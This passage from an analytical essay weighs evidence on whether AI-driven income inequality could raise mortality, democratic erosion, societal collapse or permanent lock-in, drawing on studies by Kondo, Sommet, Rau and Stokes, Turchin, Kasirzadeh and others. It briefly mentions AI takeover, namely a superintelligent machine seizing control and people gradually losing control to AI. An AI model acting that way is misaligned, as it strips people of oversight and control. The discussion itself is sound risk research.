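Surveys can help to settle how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as people get richer, but not whether a benefit of a given size matters more when it goes to someone worse off. People who hold the priority view think it does, so they would choose a higher ε than the surveys alone support.

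A rise of 0.10 in the Gini coefficient would be very large. *Causal Assessment of Income Inequality on Self-Rated Health and All-Cause Mortality* (Shimonovich, Campbell and colleagues, 2024) reports that Britain's coefficient rose from 0.25 in 1979 to 0.34 in 1990, and America's from 0.36 to 0.41 over the same period. Researchers regard both changes as substantial.

The lognormal assumption also matters because the same rise in the Gini coefficient can occur without anyone losing income. If the world economy grew by a third and a tiny group of AI owners received all the new income, everyone else would earn what they did before, but the Gini coefficient would still rise from 0.60 to about 0.70 and the Atkinson loss from 51% to about 63%. The Atkinson index compares the actual distribution with an equal division of current world income, so it counts gains that most people never received as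 a loss. Forecasting harm therefore requires more than a forecast of the Gini coefficient.

### Deaths in unequal places

Inequality may also shorten lives. An unequal society may have more poor people, and poverty is bad for health. More controversially, some researchers think large inequalities harm everyone, including the well-off, because people trust each other less and feel stressed when they compare themselves unfavourably with others.

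Kondo, Sembajwe and colleagues (2009) looked for this wider effect in *Income inequality, mortality, and self rated health*, which pooled nine studies that followed almost 60 million people and accounted for each person's own economic position. Each additional 0.05 in the local Gini coefficient was associated with an 8% higher risk of death. The link was clear mainly where the coefficient was 0.3 or more.

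From this they estimated that 30 mostly rich countries could avert more than 1.5 million deaths, or 9.6% of deaths between the ages of 15 and 60, by bringing their Gini coefficients below 0.3. The estimate assumes that inequality causes the extra deaths, that the 0.3 threshold is real, and that results from a handful of countries, including the United States, New Zealand and several Nordic ones, apply to all 30. Their figures imply that inequality raises the risk of early death by 38% in Mexico, compared with 11% in the United States.

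Kondo and colleagues do not say what period the 1.5 million deaths cover. Shimonovich and colleagues describe the toll as yearly, but that is hard to reconcile with the 9.6%. If 1.5 million were 9.6% of yearly deaths between the ages of 15 and 60, there would be almost 16 million such deaths a year. Only about 10 million people of all ages died each year in those countries at the time. Most of them were over 60, so preventing 9.6% of deaths between 15 and 60 would save at most a few hundred thousand lives a year.

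The weakest assumption is that inequality causes the extra deaths. An unequal region may also have, for example, worse race relations or a less generous government, and either could explain its higher death rate. When Kondo and colleagues used versions of three studies that adjusted for unmeasured differences between regions, the extra risk fell from 8% to 2%. At 2%, the estimate of 1.5 million deaths would fall to roughly 400,000.

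Shimonovich and colleagues also estimated 2%, from 14 studies of more than 10 million people, with an uncertainty range from no effect to 4%. They rated half the studies as having a serious risk of bias and concluded that the evidence is too limited to support a causal effect. It is also too limited to rule one out. None of the mortality studies compared whole countries, and only one came close to an experiment. That study used a Swedish policy that assigned refugees to municipalities partly at random between 1987 and 1994, so the refugees did not simply choose how unequal their municipality was.

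The mortality estimates in all these studies exclude, by design, the harm people suffer from their own low income. If hiring software kept a man out of work for years and he died early as a result, the studies would attribute his death to his income or unemployment, not to the inequality around him. For algorithmic systems, this direct harm from poverty could easily be more important than the harm from inequality itself.

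### Well-being and mental health

A meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many earlier ones) found no overall effect of economic inequality on well-being or mental health. Nicolas Sommet, a social psychologist at the University of Lausanne, and four colleagues published it in *Nature* in November 2025. Sommet had begun his research convinced that unequal societies make people unhappy.

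LIVES Centre's *A meta-analysis challenges the link between economic inequality and mental health* (2026), an account from the research centre where Sommet works, reports that the team combined 168 studies covering more than 11 million people. The largest earlier attempt had found 24 studies. Because journals rarely publish studies that find no effect, the team also asked researchers in the field for unpublished results. The average effect was so close to zero that the team treated it as equivalent to none. A separate check using the Gallup World Poll, with up to 2 million respondents in more than 150 countries, gave the same result.

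About 80% of the 168 studies had a high risk of bias, which weakens any average of them, though the Gallup check makes the result harder to dismiss. The title of Conversable Economist's blog post about the study, *Economic inequality does not cause lower subjective ratings of well being* (2026), overstates the finding. Many of the underlying studies are surveys, which are poor evidence of causation, and an average of zero can hide harm to some people. Sommet's team found that greater inequality was associated with worse mental health in low-income populations. It was also associated with greater distress when inflation was high, but with slightly better well-being when prices were stable. These patterns come from a secondary analysis, so they are less secure than the main result.

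The finding may be consistent with the Atkinson calculation. If an extra dollar does less for the rich, more unequal places should be less happy on average, but the expected difference is tiny. If a country's Gini coefficient rose from 0.30 to 0.35 while average income stayed the same, the figure that Schmidt and Juijn cite implies that average life satisfaction would fall by about 0.025 points on the roughly ten-point scale that surveys usually use. A difference that small could easily go undetected. People may also judge their lives partly by their rank, in which case widening the income gaps between ranks would change little, since everyone would keep the same rank.

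Schmidt and Juijn supported their case against inequality partly with research linking it to poor mental health and low trust. Sommet's result undermines the part about mental health but leaves their main argument, about diminishing marginal utility, mostly intact. Sommet's own conclusion is close to Frankfurt's. He thinks governments that want happier citizens should try to lift people out of poverty instead of focusing on inequality.

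### Measured against other catastrophes

On Bostrom and Cirkovic's rough scale, 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of economic loss is clearly a global catastrophe. If the 1.5 million deaths are a yearly toll, inequality in rich countries would cause 10 million deaths in under seven years. At 200,000 deaths a year, it would take 50 years, and if the link isn't causal, inequality would never reach that threshold. The mortality evidence is too uncertain to establish that inequality is a catastrophe on this scale.

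The Atkinson calculation gives a much bigger number. World output is more than $110 trillion a year. If the global Gini coefficient rose from 0.60 to 0.70 with no growth, the additional loss of 15 percentage points would be worth more than $16 trillion a year, which exceeds the threshold in the first year.

However, the same method puts the cost of existing inequality, 51% of world income, at about $56 trillion a year, which would amount to a new global catastrophe roughly every nine weeks. A shortfall compared with a perfectly equal world is not the kind of economic loss Bostrom and Cirkovic had in mind, and a scale that treats the two alike no longer identifies unusual events. Some people may still accept the conclusion, on the grounds that extreme poverty is an ongoing disaster that rich societies have learned to ignore.

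The same change looks mild in surveys of life satisfaction. A rise in the global Gini coefficient from 0.60 to 0.70 without growth would lower average satisfaction by about 0.16 points out of 10. Across 8 billion people, the total loss would be the same as if 160 million people fell from 9 to 1. The two outcomes are equally bad only if small losses to many people can add up to something as bad as terrible losses to a few, which philosophers also dispute. The average may be misleading in any case. The surveys imply that halving someone's income costs 0.3 points whether they are rich or poor, but for a family that already spends most of its money on food, it could mean hunger.

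The strongest case for calling the inequality catastrophic is therefore the harm to people near the bottom. In the lognormal scenario without growth, hundreds of millions of people would lose at least half their income, which would seriously harm well-being in much of the world even if nobody could count the deaths. If AI owners instead collected new wealth while everyone else's income stayed the same, the Gini coefficient would rise by the same amount without this harm.

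### How much of the harm algorithms add

Most of the inequality in these calculations is older than AI. Only the part that algorithmic systems add can count towards the risk they pose, and it is usually a small part of the total.

In the imaginary country from the discussion of capital, the top tenth received 46% of all income when the capital share was 40%, and 54% when it was 60%. If everyone in the top tenth earned the same, and so did everyone in the rest of the population, the Gini coefficient would equal the top tenth's share of income minus its share of the population. It would rise by 0.08, from 0.36 to 0.44. A capital share three percentage points higher, about what Makridis and Johnston's figures imply for an American industry more exposed to AI, would add only 0.012.

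Suppose that 10 million people die each year in the affected countries, that the two estimates of extra mortality are accurate, and that inequality causes the extra deaths.

| Rise in the Gini coefficient | Extra deaths a year if each 0.05 adds 8% | Extra deaths a year if each 0.05 adds 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 190,000 | 50,000 |
| 0.08 | 1.3 million | 320,000 |

The total reaches 10 million in less than eight years in the worst case in the table, and in about two centuries in the mildest. The larger shift is hypothetical, and the pandemic may have contributed as much as AI to the smaller one. So even if Kondo and colleagues' highest estimate is correct, there is no evidence that AI has so far caused deaths on a catastrophic scale by increasing income inequality.

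Attribution also requires a comparison, and two are reasonable. Suppose again that the global Gini coefficient rises from 0.60 to 0.70, but that AI also makes average income 44% higher than it would have been. The median person is then no poorer than in a world without AI, but 31% poorer than in a world where AI raised everyone's income by 44%. People usually call something a catastrophe when it leaves the world worse than it was, which favours the first comparison. Parfit's priority view favours the second, at least if the fairer outcome was possible. Bostrom's idea of existential risk can also include a permanently missed opportunity, so a huge benefit that most of humanity never received could count even if nobody became poorer.

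Gini coefficients also miss much of the harm from unfair decisions, such as sicker patients losing places in a hospital's care programme. A researcher would have to count that harm directly and then subtract the harm the hospital's previous selection method would have done. Nobody has made such a count for health care, hiring or benefits across a whole country or worldwide.

Even a perfect count of the victims could not be divided into those harmed by software and those harmed by other causes, because some harms need both. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved both a risk model and a harsh repayment rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rule alone would have ruined 100 families, the model alone 20, and the two together 300. Removing the model would then save 200 families, and removing the rule would save 280. These add up to 480, more than the 300 victims, because many families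 were ruined only by the combination. The 200 is the right figure for deciding whether to switch the model off, but adding up the harm from algorithms, harsh laws and underfunded agencies in this way would count some families more than once.

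## How inequality could make collapse or disaster more likely

Even if the inequality that AI adds killed few people directly, it could still matter by making a war, a pandemic or the breakdown of a state more likely. For example, a government that few people trust may struggle to enforce a quarantine, and a bitterly divided country may elect a leader who takes more risks with nuclear weapons. Evidence for such harm has to come from politics and history as well as economics.

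### From income gaps to existential risk

In a 2021 working paper, Schmidt and Juijn observed that philosophers had not yet connected economic inequality with existential risk. They proposed several ways unequal incomes could raise that risk.

Inequality may worsen climate change. In rich countries, recent studies link greater income inequality with higher carbon emissions, even after accounting for national income. People in unequal societies may work longer hours and buy more to keep up with their neighbours, and wealthy industries may have enough influence to block regulation. In poor countries, greater inequality is linked with lower emissions, because people who escape poverty use more fossil fuel, for instance when they buy a first car. Schmidt and Juijn doubt that climate change is the greatest existential risk, but it could worsen other risks by causing conflict over water or driving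 people from their homes.

Inequality may also weaken public institutions, which help with almost every danger. Schmidt and Juijn compare good institutions to a strong immune system because they protect even against threats that nobody has identified yet. They worry about *elite capture*, in which a rich minority steers laws and public spending towards its own interests. Oil, gas and weapons companies, for example, are well-organised lobbyists with mostly short-term aims. Low trust could do similar damage, because people who distrust the state and each other are less willing to contribute to shared protection.

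Inequality could lead to disaster most directly through conflict. Schmidt and Juijn cite research suggesting that political polarisation makes violence more likely, both within and between countries. Governments in conflict may build more dangerous weapons, or launch the ones they have by mistake. It is harder to show that inequality causes polarisation. Over some periods, the correlation between American income inequality and polarisation in the House of Representatives is as high as 0.95 (1 is a perfect correlation). But both rose for decades, and any two things that rise steadily over the same years will be strongly correlated. Schmidt and Juijn accept that part of the link probably exists because polarisation increases inequality or because some third factor affects both.

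Their most speculative argument is that low inequality may encourage a culture of cooperation and concern for outsiders, including future generations. Such attitudes could help a society develop the judgement it needs for a powerful technology before that technology arrives. More equal countries do give more development aid, but generous attitudes could have caused their equality rather than resulted from it.

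### Growth, rich donors and other complications

Inequality could also lower existential risk. If it slows economic growth, and growth brings dangerous technologies sooner, an unequal society would have more time to prepare for them. The study that Schmidt and Juijn trust most, economist Federico Cingano's analysis of rich countries, found that a 0.01 reduction in the Gini coefficient was associated with about 0.15 percentage points more growth a year. If that held for larger changes, a rise of 0.08 would reduce annual growth by 1.2 points and leave the economy about a quarter smaller after 25 years than it would otherwise have been. Earlier studies disagree even about whether inequality slows growth or speeds it up.

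Growth can also make people safer. Richer societies can afford vaccines and clean energy, and people in a growing economy can gain without taking from each other. Schmidt and Juijn tentatively think growth is good for the long-term future but leave this route uncertain. Cingano found no slowdown when the very rich got richer. A windfall for the owners of AI companies might therefore have little effect on growth, while falling wages among the bottom 40% of households could slow it considerably.

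Wealthy donors are another complication, because they fund a significant part of the research on existential risk. Schmidt and Juijn reply that a modest reduction in income inequality would leave plenty of large fortunes. They are probably right, but they are conceding that some inequality of wealth may be useful. They also doubt that rich people, who tend to be more patient investors, would use political power to protect the future, since wanting a good return over ten or twenty years is very different from caring about people who will live a thousand years from now.

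Schmidt and Juijn limit their argument to inequality in after-tax income within rich countries. AI may concentrate wealth more than income, and may widen gaps between countries, but they leave both to later research. They suggest, however, that poor countries might be less willing to cooperate with much richer ones on global dangers. They call their long-term case speculative, and defend using weak evidence on the grounds that human extinction cannot ethically be tested.

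They conclude that reducing inequality would probably reduce existential risk, because most of the considerations support this. But the arguments about institutions, trust, conflict and culture all depend on the assumption that inequality damages the way people govern themselves. If that assumption is wrong, most of the case fails.

### Trust and the death toll of disasters

Florian Jehn, who researches global catastrophes, and his colleagues make a more confident case in a 2026 preprint, *Inequality's contribution to global catastrophic risk*. In a post about it, Jehn describes two pathways. First, inequality erodes trust and information sharing, which makes it harder for any society to act together. Second, it is especially damaging to democracies, which the preprint identifies as the form of government that invests most in preventing global catastrophes. Jehn and his colleagues conclude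 that redistribution is "necessary to avoid the worst catastrophes".

Studies of deaths in natural disasters provide some evidence that inequality makes disasters worse. Kahn (2005), in *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, compared 73 countries between 1980 and 2002. Rich countries had as many disasters as poor ones but fewer deaths. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths. Schmidt and Juijn report that, in the same study, more equal countries had significantly lower death rates than less equal ones with similar national incomes. Hanley, Kuhfuss and Findlay (2017) also studied 73 countries and found that income inequality had a significant effect on both deaths and the number of disasters. Inequality could affect the number because researchers often count a hurricane as a disaster only if it harms enough people.

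These results may partly reflect causation in the other direction, since a flood can widen the income gap by destroying the homes and livelihoods of people without insurance. A regional flood is also an imperfect model for a global catastrophe. Undamaged regions and foreign governments can send help after a flood, but a worldwide disaster might leave nobody able to help. National income also affects the death toll, so a rich and unequal country could still be safer than a poor and equal one. The evidence makes it plausible that redistribution would save lives in a disaster, but it does not show that redistribution is necessary to prevent one.

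Inequality might even limit the spread of some crises. *Crisis Propagation in a Heterogeneous Self-Reflexive DSGE Model* (2021) models an economy in which a loss of confidence can spread from household to household. In this model, greater inequality generally made a population-wide crisis less likely, because panic more often stayed within one part of the population. The economists who built the model warn that this conclusion may be misleading because they left out the effect of inequality on trust, which they think would make an unequal society less stable.

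### How often unequal democracies erode

The pathway through democracy has better statistical evidence. *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* (Rau and Stokes, 2024) examined 92 countries from 1995 to 2020. Democratic erosion occurs when elected leaders weaken the checks on their own power, for example by harassing journalists or packing the courts. The study used expert ratings to identify it, and counted a country only if its ratings fell significantly within five years on at least one check by courts or the legislature and at least one check by voters, the press or civil society. It found 23 spells of erosion in 22 countries, lasting nine years on average.

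If *p* is the probability that a democracy is eroding in a given year, and *G* is its Gini coefficient multiplied by 100, their simplest model is

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = −4.934 + 0.067*G*.

Each additional point of *G* multiplies the odds of erosion by about 1.07. The model gives a 4% probability of erosion for a country as equal as Sweden (*G* = 26.4 in 2017), 8.4% for one as unequal as the United States (38.4), and 31% for South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the data.

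These are the chances that a country is in a spell of erosion, not that it begins one. If spells last nine years, a country as unequal as the United States would enter one roughly once a century, and one as unequal as Sweden about once every two centuries.

The same equation can turn a forecast of AI's effect on inequality into an estimate of political risk. In the imaginary country discussed earlier, the Gini coefficient rose by 0.012 after a small shift of income from labour to capital, about the size recent data suggest, and by 0.08 after a large, hypothetical one. Suppose that inequality causes erosion, that taxes do nothing to soften the change, and that the country starts from the American level of inequality. The smaller shift would then raise the probability of erosion only slightly, from 8.4% to about 9%, while the larger one would raise it to between 13% and 14%.

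Rau and Stokes tested the link between inequality and democratic erosion in more than 100 versions of their model. It held for wealth as well as income, and without the United States in the data. Old democracies were no safer from erosion than new ones, although age used to protect democracies against military coups. The link also remained after they accounted for polarisation, which they think is one way inequality leads to erosion. They think erosion is unlikely to be the cause of inequality, since incomes became more equal under some leaders who weakened democracy, such as Evo Morales in Bolivia and Rafael Correa in Ecuador.

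The result also held when Rau and Stokes compared countries with themselves over time, which rules out permanent differences, such as a colonial past, as the explanation. But this type of model uses only data from countries where democracy eroded at some point, and there were 22 of them. The 1,922 yearly observations contain just 23 spells of erosion, and the 100 versions all draw on much the same events. The expert ratings could also be biased, for example if experts judge a country more harshly once its leader has a bad reputation.

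Ansell and Samuels (2018) had earlier found "no clear evidence" across countries that inequality damages the quality of democracy. In Brazil, inequality fell in the 2000s but democracy did not improve. In Turkey, democracy declined without any apparent change in inequality. They argue that rich people have little reason to attack democracy, because it protects their property better than dictatorship does. This contradicts Rau and Stokes less than it seems to, because they mainly blame resentful voters who elect ambitious leaders, and democracy could erode that way even if the rich would prefer to keep it. The two studies also measure different outcomes. The general quality of a democracy can stagnate for years without a leader attacking the courts.

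Democratic erosion falls well short of collapse. Of the democracies that Rau and Stokes counted as eroding, only Venezuela had become an autocracy by the end of their study period. For erosion to cause a global catastrophe, a weakened government would also have to fail at something the whole world depends on, such as containing a virus or controlling nuclear weapons.

### Theories of collapse

Modern data cover only a few decades, and no large, rich country has collapsed in that time, so some researchers have turned to older societies. Peter Turchin, who began his career as an ecologist, has spent more than twenty years building mathematical models of political breakdown, drawing partly on earlier work by the sociologist Jack Goldstone. His theory combines two processes.

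*Popular immiseration* occurs when ordinary people's wages lag behind economic growth. Much of the gain from growth then goes to the rich, whose numbers increase. This leads to *elite overproduction*, in which more people have the wealth or education to expect a powerful position than there are positions to fill. Some of those who miss out turn against the system, and they have the money, skills and connections to organise a discontented population. Turchin thinks the poor seldom overthrow a state without such leaders.

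He combines these pressures in an index of political stress:

stress = mass mobilisation potential × elite mobilisation potential × state fiscal distress.

The first term grows when wages fall relative to output per person, and when more of the population is young or lives in cities. The elite term grows when more elites compete for government posts and when their average income falls. Fiscal distress grows with public debt and distrust of the state. Because Turchin multiplies the three terms, moderate changes can have a large combined effect. If each term rose by 20%, stress would rise by 73% (1.2³ ≈ 1.73).

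Turchin measures wages relative to output, so his index can rise even while workers get richer. If AI reduced workers' share of output from 60% to 57%, the wage component would raise mass mobilisation potential by only about 5%. The effect on elites might be larger, because a lasting slowdown in hiring young graduates would produce the surplus of educated, disappointed people that Turchin considers most dangerous.

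In 2010, Turchin predicted in the journal *Nature* that instability in the United States and Western Europe would increase over the following decade. Supporters point to the unrest of 2020 and the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The forecast was good but broad, and the United States did not collapse. The index also does not measure how much stress a state can survive.

Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at the University of Cambridge, examined more than 400 societies over 5,000 years for *Goliath's Curse* (2025), according to Live Forever Club's summary of press coverage of the book, *Global collapse looms unless inequality ends and power is fairly shared* (2025). Kemp calls societies built on domination "Goliaths". In his account, they arose where rulers could tax stored grain, control the best weapons and stop people from leaving for land elsewhere. Elites then competed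 for wealth and status at everyone else's expense, until the society collapsed after a drought, invasion or rebellion that it might once have survived.

According to *Cursed by inequality*, the Fairness Foundation's account of a talk by Kemp, rising inequality "hollows out social resilience" before every major collapse. Kemp also argues that many collapses were good for ordinary people, who escaped taxes and forced labour. After the Western Roman Empire fell, for example, people in its former territories grew taller. He expects a modern collapse to be much worse because states now have nuclear weapons, few people could return to farming, and trade has joined the world into a single system that could fail everywhere at once.

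### Problems with the historical evidence

Historians have long been wary of general theories of collapse, partly because of how their proponents select cases. Almost every large state before the twentieth century was very unequal, so a researcher who studies collapsed states will find inequality in nearly all of them. Suppose that 90 of 100 states were highly unequal, and that 30% of both the unequal states and the others collapsed. Then 27 of the 30 collapses would have happened in unequal states, even though inequality made no difference. A fair test would compare the rate of collapse in more and less unequal societies, but there are few equal states to compare. Some very unequal societies, including the Roman Empire, also lasted for centuries.

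The data are poor as well. No ancient government recorded the distribution of income, so researchers estimate it from the sizes of houses, the contents of graves and the heights of skeletons. From these they can tell that one city was more unequal than another, but rarely whether inequality rose in the decades just before a collapse. Researchers can also easily mistake gaps in the record for evidence. In 2021, Turchin and his co-authors retracted a paper in *Nature* about the origins of belief in moralising gods after critics showed that they had recorded missing data as evidence that such beliefs were absent. The paper was not about inequality, but databases of ancient societies have similar gaps on many subjects. Historians also disagree about what counts as a collapse, and many describe the end of Roman rule in western Europe as a slow transformation.

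Decline could also cause inequality. When a state weakens, landowners can avoid its taxes and seize their neighbours' land, so rising inequality may be a symptom of a collapse that has already begun. In *The Great Leveler* (2017), however, the historian Walter Scheidel argues that mass warfare, revolution, state failure and plague have done the most to reduce inequality. The Black Death, for instance, killed so many workers that the survivors in much of western Europe could demand higher wages.

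Present conditions also show that extreme inequality does not reliably cause revolt. The richest tenth of the world's people receive 53% of all income and own 75% of all wealth, while the poorest half own 2%. The Conversation's *Inequality alone doesn’t cause civil unrest* (2025) argues that internet access supplies the missing "spark" for unrest. If so, a country can be very unequal for a long time and become unstable only when something else changes. This makes the effect of inequality alone harder to isolate, but inequality could still be a risk factor.

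### Small harms and a sudden trigger

Most of this research contains little about AI, but the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has a theory of how AI could gradually make a society fragile. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), she contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a superintelligent machine seizing control, with an accumulative one. Under her *accumulative hypothesis*, many smaller disruptions weaken a society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

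Kasirzadeh explains the mechanism using systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect each other. A fault in one part can spread to others and grow as it spreads. For example, a trading error can set off automatic sales by other firms' software, which push prices down and set off more sales. A healthy system usually absorbs such shocks, but as damage accumulates it loses the ability to correct itself, and a shock it would once have survived can bring it down. She compares this with climate change, in which each emission is minor but their combined effect may be irreversible.

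She illustrates the hypothesis with an imaginary world in 2040.

1. AI-generated falsehoods have made rational public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals can break into ordinary household devices.
2. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Companies have resisted the taxes needed for an adequate basic income, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth.
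3. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Financial markets crash, and protests and riots follow.
4. Distrust prevents governments from restoring order or working together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, economic disruption makes markets fragile before the attack and leaves many people with little reason to support the existing order afterwards. But the attack does not depend on inequality, and four other kinds of harm also weaken the society. Kasirzadeh does not consider whether the same blackout would have destroyed a world with the same technology and a fairer distribution of wealth. Her figures are part of a thought experiment, not a forecast. The richest 10% own about 75% of the world's wealth today, and in her scenario the richest 0.1% would own almost as much within fifteen years.

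Kasirzadeh presents the hypothesis as an alternative to Ord's view of existential catastrophe. She quotes him as using the word for "a single decisive event" and excluding a combination of events that is merely bad in total. Under that definition, researchers could overlook a slow decline until it was too late. But the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Her own scenario has a decisive moment, the cyberattack, and the long decline before it fits Ord's idea of a risk factor. They differ mainly over where to look for the cause. Someone who investigated only the blackout would blame poor cybersecurity, while Kasirzadeh would also blame the years of mass unemployment and distrust that made it fatal. (In accounts of gradual disempowerment, by contrast, people can lose control to AI without any breakdown.)

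She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. Connection explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent. Survivors would still have books, tools and much of their knowledge, and the world economy recovered from the pandemic she cites.

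Another objection is that nobody could track so many small harms or predict their combined effect. Kasirzadeh answers that the world is this complicated, and that researchers should develop computer simulations and watch for early warning signs. She leaves the critical thresholds for future work. Without them, the hypothesis is difficult to test, because if a society survives a shock, a supporter can always say that it had not yet reached its threshold.

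### AI's effects on other dangers

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen trace more specific paths from existing AI to known dangers. Rivalry over AI, for instance, could lead two nuclear powers to neglect safety or fear a surprise attack. Social media algorithms that promote angry posts could polarise voters, and a divided legislature might then fail to prepare for disasters. The same algorithms could spread false claims about vaccines during a pandemic.

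They draw these paths as a diagram and use it to make a rough comparison. Tension between states affects five of the six sources of risk they include, so they think it deserves particular attention. Surveillance of citizens affects only one, the possibility of a lasting repressive regime, which would be a catastrophe but not a collapse. They rightly call such comparisons highly uncertain. The diagram does not show how strong each path is, and one strong path could matter more than five weak ones.

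Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do not include income inequality among their paths. The closest is the growing power of technology companies, which could lobby to prevent regulation. This account therefore supports concern about unequal political power more than about unequal pay. Rau and Stokes think income inequality is a cause of polarisation, so the diagram could be extended to include it. But algorithms can also polarise people with similar incomes, and governments can race to build AI weapons however income is distributed among their citizens. Much of the danger that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe would remain in a society without large income gaps.

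### The missing estimate

The weakest part of the argument is that it has no estimate of how much risk a given rise in inequality adds. Economists have rough forecasts of AI's effect on incomes, and Rau and Stokes's figures suggest how much more often democracies might erode as a result, if inequality causes the erosion. But nobody has measured how much more likely a nuclear war or an uncontrolled pandemic becomes when a democracy erodes or trust declines. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen propose adding numbers to their diagram but warn that this would be "both challenging and speculative".

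Ord guesses that removing great-power war would reduce existential risk over the next century by one in sixty. Suppose that AI-driven inequality makes such a war slightly more likely, and that the existential risk from war rises in proportion. The added risk then depends heavily on how much more likely war becomes, which is unknown. The percentages in the first column are invented.

| Relative increase in the chance of great-power war | Added existential risk over a century | Expected deaths if the catastrophe killed 8 billion people |
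|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 6,000 | 1.3 million |
| 5% | 1 in 1,200 | 6.7 million |
| 20% | 1 in 300 | 27 million |

Even the smallest increase in the table would justify some effort to prevent it, and the largest would make inequality a major risk factor. The evidence does not show that any row is more likely than another. Inequality could also have no effect on the risk, or even reduce it if slower growth delayed dangerous technologies enough to outweigh the damage to politics.

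A single worldwide figure might be misleading because a few governments control most of the nuclear weapons and the most advanced AI. An increase in inequality that destabilised the United States or China could endanger everyone, while the same increase in Portugal would probably not. Researchers could compare how well countries with similar incomes but different levels of inequality coped with shocks that hit many countries at once, such as COVID-19. The results would be more useful for predicting the next pandemic than a nuclear war, which might depend on the decisions of a handful of people over a few hours.

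## Whether the inequality could become permanent

Inequality could be an existential catastrophe only if it were permanent. A benefits rule that ruins thousands of families is a grave injustice, but a later parliament can repeal it and compensate the survivors. If nobody could ever repeal it, it would harm every later generation too.

### Lock-in and unrecoverable dystopia

In *The Precipice*, Ord calls one kind of existential catastrophe an *unrecoverable dystopia*, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form it can never escape. He describes three ways this could happen. People might hate the world they live in but be unable to coordinate to change it, a small group might impose it on everyone else, or most people might want it because their values are mistaken. Extreme inequality could persist through failed coordination if every country wanted to tax the owners of machines but feared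 they would move abroad, or by force if the owners controlled the army.

Permanent inequality would not necessarily be a dystopia. If everyone lived well and a few families owned distant galaxies, most of humanity's potential might still be intact.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses *lock-in* to mean a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) distinguishes this from *path dependence*, in which past decisions only influence later ones. Sunk costs, organisational routines and the difficulty of getting everyone to switch together can turn path dependence into lock-in, even if the original choice was poor.

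Evidence that inequality can persist for several generations is only weak evidence that it could become permanent. If an unequal order has a 1% chance of ending each year, it has about a 37% chance of surviving a century but only about one chance in 23,000 of surviving a thousand years. For it to have a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, its yearly chance of ending would have to be about 0.01%.

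### How ownership could become lasting power

Restrepo (2025) concludes that labour's share of income would approach zero if AI could do all economically valuable work. Nearly all income would then go to the owners of machines and computing power, and people who started with nothing could no longer get rich by working.

Small differences between owners would then compound. If two equal fortunes grow at 6% and 3% a year, the ratio between them after *t* years is (1.06/1.03)ᵗ. The faster-growing fortune might earn better returns, or both might earn 6% while the owner of the slower one spends half the proceeds. Rates of return could be much higher in a fully automated economy, where machines build more machines, and the same difference in spending habits would then increase the ratio much faster.

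| Years | Ratio if the fortunes grow at 6% and 3% | Ratio if they grow at 30% and 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| 50 | 4.2 | 460 |
| 100 | 18 | 210,000 |

Wealth can also buy political influence, which can protect wealth. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a possible feedback loop in which AI owners turn economic power into political power and most people's interests gradually stop affecting major decisions. How much influence money buys today is disputed. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) compared 1,779 proposed policy changes with public opinion. It found that average citizens' preferences had almost no effect on what the government did, after accounting for the preferences of the affluent and of organised interest groups. But critics who reanalysed the data found that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about nine proposals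 in ten, and that when they disagreed, the rich won only slightly more often. The data show that the rich have not captured the political system, or at least that any capture is hard to detect.

Automation could weaken workers' ability to resist inequality. Strikes give workers power because employers lose money without their labour, and governments have a reason to keep workers healthy and educated because their wages provide tax revenue. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) notes that taxes take about a third of the cost of employing a worker in rich countries, while governments tax the profit from replacing that worker much more lightly. Some political scientists trace the spread of democracy to industrialisation, which gave economic power to masses of workers who could easily organise. If they are right, democracy might not survive if the economy no longer needs those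 workers.

Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone describe a similar cycle among companies in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*. A company with more data, computing power and talent builds better products, which bring in more customers and the means to acquire still more of all three. Clarke and Whittlestone distinguish gaining power from keeping it. A group could gain power suddenly, as the Spanish conquistadors did in the Americas, or gradually, as owners would if labour's share of income fell towards zero. It could then keep that power by using AI to find and suppress opponents, or by building its aims into AI systems that run much of society. Clarke and Whittlestone found very little research on how AI could reduce inequality in a lasting way, and they do not estimate how likely any of these possibilities is.

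### Piketty's argument in an automated economy

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel give the most detailed argument that AI could make inequality permanent. They start from Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), which argued that because the rich save more and earn higher returns, inequality tends to grow over generations until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it.

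Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), think Piketty was wrong about the past because machines needed workers to run them, so when the rich accumulated capital, its returns fell and wages rose. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies supports the view that machines have not been close substitutes for American labour. But if robots can run the machines, more capital no longer raises wages enough to correct the inequality.

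The starting point would already be very unequal. Trammell and Patel put the American Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for ownership of listed shares. Many poorer households own little except a home, which contributes nothing to building robots or data centres. If everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, the income Gini might settle at, say, 0.95. The highest recorded in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

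They expect the gap to keep growing instead, because some owners will save more and the rich will have better investments. While private, fast-growing AI companies often sell shares only to founders, employees and large investors. The share of American corporate capital in private companies rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% today.

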